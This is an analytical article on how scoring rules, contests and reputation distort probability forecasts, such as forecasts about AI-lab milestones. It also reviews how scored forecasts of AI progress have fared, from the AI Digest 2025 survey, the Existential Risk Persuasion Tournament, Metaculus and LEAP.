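### Risk aversion and reputation

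Risk-averse employees have a reason to hedge even when the company pays them in proportion to a proper score. Suppose it pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) for one forecast. An employee who thinks a milestone is 70% likely to be reached, and says so, gets $910 if it is reached and $510 if it isn't, or $790 on average. Reporting 50% guarantees $750. An employee who considers only this payment, and values every doubling of it equally, does best by reporting 62%.

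Spreading the same money over ten independent questions moves that person's best report to 69%, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If the questions all depend on the same new model, much of the risk remains. A $1,000 payment is small compared with an AI researcher's salary, so risk aversion should matter more for promotions and reputations than for small prizes.

Reputation can push forecasts in either direction. Suppose an employee values sounding ten percentage points more confident as much as a 0.02 improvement in Brier score, whatever the outcome. Adding x to an honest forecast then brings a reputational gain of 0.2x and worsens the expected Brier score by x². The net gain is largest at x = 0.1, so an employee who believes 70% reports 80%.

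*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers four remedies for this kind of side benefit. Only one, making the benefit the same whatever forecast a person reports, fully restores the incentive to be honest. A company could do this by not showing individual forecasts to the managers who decide on promotions. Comparing colleagues' forecasts wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because if they all inflate their forecasts equally, they look like a more confident group reporting honestly.

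### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Proofs that a scoring rule is proper normally assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption is doubtful for lab staff, because a confident internal forecast may attract people and computing power to a project.

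Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts. Such a forecast is honest if it equals the probability the forecaster holds after making it. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance if an employee says 60%, and the chance rises two points for every ten points added to the forecast. The only honest report is 60%, but the best expected Brier score comes from saying 63%, which raises the actual chance to 61%. If the chance instead rises five points for every ten, the best report is 100%, although the actual chance is then only 80%. The employee scores better by making the outcome more certain, even though the forecast is further from the actual chance.

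Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring report between 0 and 100% is almost never honest, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events. In their simulations with a quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like if the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

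When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one probability can also be accurate. In their example, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and if it announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run becomes the announced figure. The expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for either of the others. A forecaster who wants a good score would therefore rather announce 90% than 60%, even though that makes a bank run more likely. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model.

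Lab staff can influence outcomes through their work as well as their forecasts. After reporting a probability r, an employee's Brier score is better by 2r − 1 if the answer is yes than if it is no. Someone who said 90% therefore scores 0.8 better if the milestone happens than if it doesn't, and the reverse is true for someone who said 10%. If the milestone is a dangerous capability, the second person has a reason not to run a test that could reveal it. Hiding forecasts until the deadline would stop them from influencing colleagues, but it wouldn't remove this incentive. Before anyone forecasts, a company should decide which employees can substantially affect the answer to a question and leave that question out of their scores.

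### A lottery instead of a ranking

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. With a fixed set of rival forecasts, such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different forecasts must have the same chance of winning. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds of winning.

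For one question with n forecasters, it works as follows:

1. Give each forecaster a quality score of one minus their Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. Subtract the average quality score of all the other forecasters.
3. Divide the difference by n and add 1/n. The result is the forecaster's chance of winning.
4. Draw one winner using those chances.

Suppose three employees say 90%, 70% and 50%.

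| Report | Quality if yes | Chance of winning if yes | Quality if no | Chance of winning if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 38.7% | 0.19 | 18.7% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 34.7% | 0.51 | 34.7% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 26.7% | 0.75 | 46.7% |

Each person's chance of winning rises in a straight line with their own quality score, and their report can't change the others' scores. They therefore maximise their chance of winning by minimising their expected Brier score, which requires an honest report. The chances always add up to 100%. Dividing each quality score by the group's total would also ensure this, but it would break the argument for honest reporting, because the total depends on the outcome.

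The subtraction comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which used it for payments. Another advantage of the lottery version is that risk aversion doesn't matter, because there is only one prize and everybody prefers a higher chance of winning it.

For several questions, the company can average each person's chances across the questions and draw once. This keeps everyone honest even if the questions are related, but the best forecaster wins much less often. Take the earlier contest over ten questions between a forecaster who rightly believes 90% and a rival who says 50%:

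| How the company chooses the winner | Chance that the better forecaster wins |
|---|---|
| Best total score, both honest | 95.9% |
| Best total score, leader hedges to 70% | 99.3% |
| One lottery with averaged chances | 58% |
| One lottery per question, most wins takes the prize | 69% |

With nine such rivals instead of one, the averaged lottery would give her an 11.6% chance, barely above the 10% from a random draw. With n forecasters, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, however good they are. Witkowski and colleagues show that for one question and two forecasters, under some technical conditions, no other method that makes honesty the best strategy chooses the better forecaster more often.

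The version with a separate lottery for each question becomes more accurate as questions are added, but it needs many more questions than a simple ranking does. It also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are independent, which is a poor assumption for AI milestones. Frongillo and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on competitions, proposed a compromise that limits how much a small change in a forecast can affect the chance of winning. Forecasters then report something close to their beliefs, and the method needs far fewer questions than the lotteries.

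Organisers don't seem to want these methods. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either the lotteries or the compromise, and they think randomness is an important reason. Their alternative compares each person's forecasts with the average forecast of the most accurate other participants, instead of with the outcomes. They tested it on two past competitions, one with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters and the other with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. In both, the new scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did.

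This method addresses luck more convincingly than dishonesty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when the scorer knows the true probabilities, under certain assumptions about the forecasters' beliefs, but they don't prove this for the method itself. Comparing people with their peers would also penalise an employee who knew something that the best other forecasters didn't.

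A lab can often avoid the problem by dividing the prize. If it has $10,000 to award, it can pay each employee a share equal to their chance of winning the lottery. The total cost is fixed, nobody's payment depends on a random draw, and employees who aren't averse to risk do best by reporting their true probabilities. The lottery is useful mainly for prizes that can't be split, such as a single promotion.

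A company that ranks its staff can still reduce the distortion. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first question resolves, and Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less of the leaderboard. Both make it harder for people to know whether they are ahead or behind. Neither would stop someone from distorting her forecasts if she already knows that she is much better informed than her colleagues.

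### Whether real forecasters do this

The clearest evidence comes from people who have described their own strategies. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the data science platform Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prize-winning top five. MacKay's account of his football tournament describes a leader who hedged.

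These cases show that capable people respond to such incentives, but not how many do. Winners are also unrepresentative, because someone who exaggerated and lost is less likely to give an interview. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen argue that Metaculus tournaments reward people for distorting their probabilities to reach the top few places, but they don't measure how often forecasters do this.

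Past forecasts alone can't show whether people were overconfident or exaggerated to win. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that competitive exaggeration makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. A manager who knew how strongly each person wanted to win could correct for this, but one who assumed that the reports were honest would blame poor judgement. To separate the two explanations, a lab could randomly assign half of its staff to compete for one prize and pay the other half in proportion to their scores, then compare how extreme the two groups' forecasts were on the same questions. It could do this as soon as the forecasts were submitted, before any milestone resolved.

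## How forecasts of AI progress have scored so far

Several groups have had their forecasts of AI progress scored, including newsletter readers, academics, superforecasters and Metaculus users. Although many people made forecasts, the scores are based on few outcomes.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Respondents could skip any question. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe five questions about benchmark scores and four about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are. The others were about the combined revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

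Epoch AI published the outcomes. The table shows the seven questions with numerical answers. For each question, between 111 and 149 people also gave a valid 80% interval, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
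| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue, three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Its largest proportional error was on public concern, where it was 3.2 times the result. A forecast that repeated the starting figures would have done much worse than the median on every question except public concern, where it would have done much better.

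### Why 421 people don't make up for seven outcomes

Averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. The survey gave respondents 35% as the best Cybench score so far. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, so everyone started from a figure ten points too low. The median forecast for Cybench missed by 20 points.

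The survey also showed respondents a starting figure for revenue that was too low. It gave $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. If respondents simply multiplied the figure they saw, about half of their miss (on a logarithmic scale) came from the survey's low starting figure and not from their view of AI.

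OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The pooled median was 40%, which was almost exactly right, although neither group's median was close. If more people had answered early, the pooled median would have been lower and the survey would look less accurate.

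Counting people instead of outcomes also causes problems in significance tests. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second scored +0.059, where higher is better. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39), and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to +0.24 for the second group's lead.

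Even a tiny p-value would have meant little here, because the test measures variation between people and treats the five results as fixed. Suppose 200 people forecast a benchmark score of about 70% and another 200 forecast about 50%. A result of 65% would put the first group ahead, and a result of 55% would put the second ahead. Either lead would be highly significant in a test over all 400 people, even though it depended on a single result.

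The evidence about which group forecasts AI better in general depends on the number of independent questions, and five benchmarks count as fewer than five. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If the differences between two forecasters' scores had a correlation of 0.3 across all seven numerical questions, the effective sample size would be 2.5 questions.

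The intervals show the same problem. Respondents gave 906 valid intervals, and 77.5% of them contained the result. If these were 906 independent tests, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be 75 to 80%, which would suggest that the respondents were well calibrated or slightly overconfident. But if we treat the seven questions as the units, the confidence interval is 67 to 87%. The data are therefore compatible with people whose 80% intervals usually hold the truth two times in three, and also with people who are somewhat too cautious. (The OSWorld share may be slightly out of date too, since Epoch AI revised that result after publishing.)

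### Three yes-or-no answers from OpenAI

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 65% for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and the other three resolved yes.

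The median forecast's Brier scores on those three were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Hedging every answer to 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The log score gives the same order, with 0.72 for the median and 0.69 for answering 50% every time.

This result depends on how the organisers resolved the weapons question. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it tracked that risk, but the organisers later counted it as a yes. Under the earlier plan, the median would have scored 0.14 and easily beaten the hedger. All three answers also came from one company's assessment of its own models.

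### Who placed well

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous. Neither Epoch AI's results nor the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names the scoring rule. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, with group averages near zero. Brier scores and the CRPS can't be negative, so the leaderboard probably compared each forecast with a baseline, such as other respondents' forecasts. A log score could produce the long tail of very bad scores, but so could other rules.

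It matters that the rule isn't named, because the log score and the CRPS can rank narrow and wide forecasts differently. The rule also had to cover the majority of respondents, who gave a median but no valid interval. A scorer can use the absolute error for them or assume a spread, and that choice would affect how they ranked against people who had stated one.

Three of the AI Futures Project's staff shared their names and rankings. Out of 413 forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 people who forecast before the o3 announcement, which means 33 of the top 41 forecast after it. The top 41 included 12% of the later forecasters and 6% of the earlier ones, so the ranking partly reflects when people submitted their forecasts.

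Nobody has published the scores by interval width, so we can't tell whether cautious or wide forecasts ranked well. The limited evidence is about where people centred their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's staff gained most on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than the median respondent, and on public concern, where they expected a smaller rise. Wider intervals would have helped most on revenue, where 42% of intervals missed the actual figure. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, the intervals were already wide enough.

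A breakdown by employer isn't possible either. The background questions listed in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* covered experience in AI, expected timelines and the risk from advanced AI, but not where people worked. About 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

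Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, came third in the survey. In a review of her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had forecast revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half the true figure. Her rank measures how she did against the other respondents on these questions, so she could place high and still make large errors.

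In January 2026 Cotra published ten new forecasts about tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave about 80% to each of five easier tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party, and about 20% to each of five harder ones, such as organising a wedding. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has her interim check from August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
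|---|---|---|
| Video games | Done | Not done |
| Logistics | Unclear | Not done |
| Video | Close | Not done |
| Game design | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done | Disputed |

The disputed task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but several readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra thought the forecast had been "beaten in spirit".

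Each of these forecasts will score 0.04 if the likelier answer turns out right and 0.64 if it doesn't. If AI can do all five easier tasks and none of the harder ones by the end of the year, Cotra's average Brier score will be 0.04. If she counts the mathematics paper as a yes, her average will rise to 0.10, so a single judgement about what "write a paper" means would more than double her score. Either figure would look good next to the 0.16 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect.

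None of the forecasts could resolve "no" before the end of the year, so the August check could only find "yes" resolutions. Those could support an 80% forecast or count against a 20% one, but not the reverse.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, and chances of 5%, 2.5% and 0.5% to three more extreme outcomes. If none of the four happens, her Brier scores for them will add up to 0.013. Someone who gave all four a 0% chance would score zero, and the difference is too small to show which of them judged the risk better.

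Her forecasts for 2026 included a median of 24 hours for the longest software task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR. By early March she thought this was clearly too low. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also ran a new public survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. Its questions run to the end of the year, so there are no final results yet.

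### A tournament with 38 resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored a broader set of forecasts, made by 169 superforecasters and subject experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These 38 questions cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

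Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

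Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results. The table shows the log scores calculated from those probabilities, where lower is better.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Log score, experts | Log score, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
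| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 2.45 | 3.77 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four. The product of their probabilities for the four results was about 65 times the superforecasters' product. That would be strong evidence of greater skill if the results were independent, but they all happened because language models in general improved faster than expected.

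The superforecasters also expected less progress than the experts in climate technology, and their greater accuracy there offset their worse forecasts on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. With more questions about AI and fewer about climate, the experts would probably have scored better overall with the same forecasts.

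The Olympiad result also involved luck. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If the organisers had set two very hard problems instead of one, the same systems would probably have missed gold, so the 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts were partly predictions of how hard the exam would be.

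The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the questions resolved by 2025 and their estimates of existential risk by 2100, so the more worried participants had been about as accurate as the less worried ones.

### Metaculus' earlier AI questions

Metaculus has a longer history of AI forecasts. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, which left almost four in ten without a usable answer after about four years.

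Metaculus also reviewed its own AI record in 2023, covering 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about dates or quantities. The Brier score depended on which questions the review counted, which is unsurprising for a sample of this size. Even if forecasters said 70% on 64 independent questions and that was the correct probability for each, bad luck alone could make their average Brier score about as bad as the score from always saying 50%.

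### One resolved milestone, or perhaps not

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, LEAP, which surveys 339 experts each month, including technical staff at leading AI companies. Forecasts differed only slightly between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. The paper counts AI company staff in the wider industry group, so it doesn't report their forecasts separately.

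For one LEAP question, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers 277 experts gave in August and September 2025. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

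On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two organisations that support the proof-checking language endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

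The question's terms don't allow the three LEAP forecasts to be marked as resolved yes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

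In December 2026 the Clay Institute called the proof historic but withheld the prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Mathematicians must first understand the proof, and computer checking alone isn't enough. The prize also can't be awarded until two years after publication, which means December 2028 even if a suitable journal published a paper immediately. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve no, although AI helped to solve the problem in 2026. A yes by the end of 2030 requires a paper by the end of 2028. The only previous award came more than seven years after publication.

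Dan Mayland, the superforecaster the institute interviewed, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, largely because Google DeepMind's chief executive had said his company might be close to solving one of the problems. The table compares his forecasts with the expert medians and adds up the scores for the three deadlines.

| 2027, 2030, 2040 | Brier, experts | Brier, Mayland | Log, experts | Log, Mayland |
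|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes (the proof itself counts) | 1.61 | 1.36 | 4.42 | 5.05 |
| No, yes, yes (Clay accepts it by 2030) | 0.81 | 0.40 | 2.23 | 1.16 |
| No, no, yes (Clay accepts it in the 2030s) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

If the proof itself counted, the Brier score would favour Mayland and the log score would favour the experts, because his 2% forecast would give him a log penalty of 3.91. Under the actual terms, Mayland scores better under both rules, clearly if Clay accepts the proof by 2030 and barely if it takes longer. The ranking therefore depends on the scoring rule and the exact terms of the question, even though everyone agrees on what happened in November.

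Whether a proof counts depends on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI system "operating independently" will solve one and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this before 2030. Alpöge guided the search himself, so his proof shouldn't count for this question even after publication.

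Summarising a forecast can easily change its meaning, as happened with LEAP. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had forecast what share of its members would choose that description in 2030, which needs to be scored differently. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

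We can't tell from the scores for the Millennium question why anyone was right. Many experts with low forecasts cited the waiting period, as Mayland did. Others thought that current AI couldn't do creative mathematics at all. Both groups will score well on the 2027 question, although the proof has shown that the second group's reason was wrong. Experts with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a different company produced the proof, and it was of a different problem.

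We also won't learn much from one event about who forecasts better. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. Suppose we initially think 50% and 10% are equally likely to be the right probability. If the question resolves yes, we should put 83% on the higher figure, since it made a yes five times as likely. If it resolves no, we should put 64% on the lower one. The three deadlines aren't three separate tests, because the same proof will probably settle all of them.
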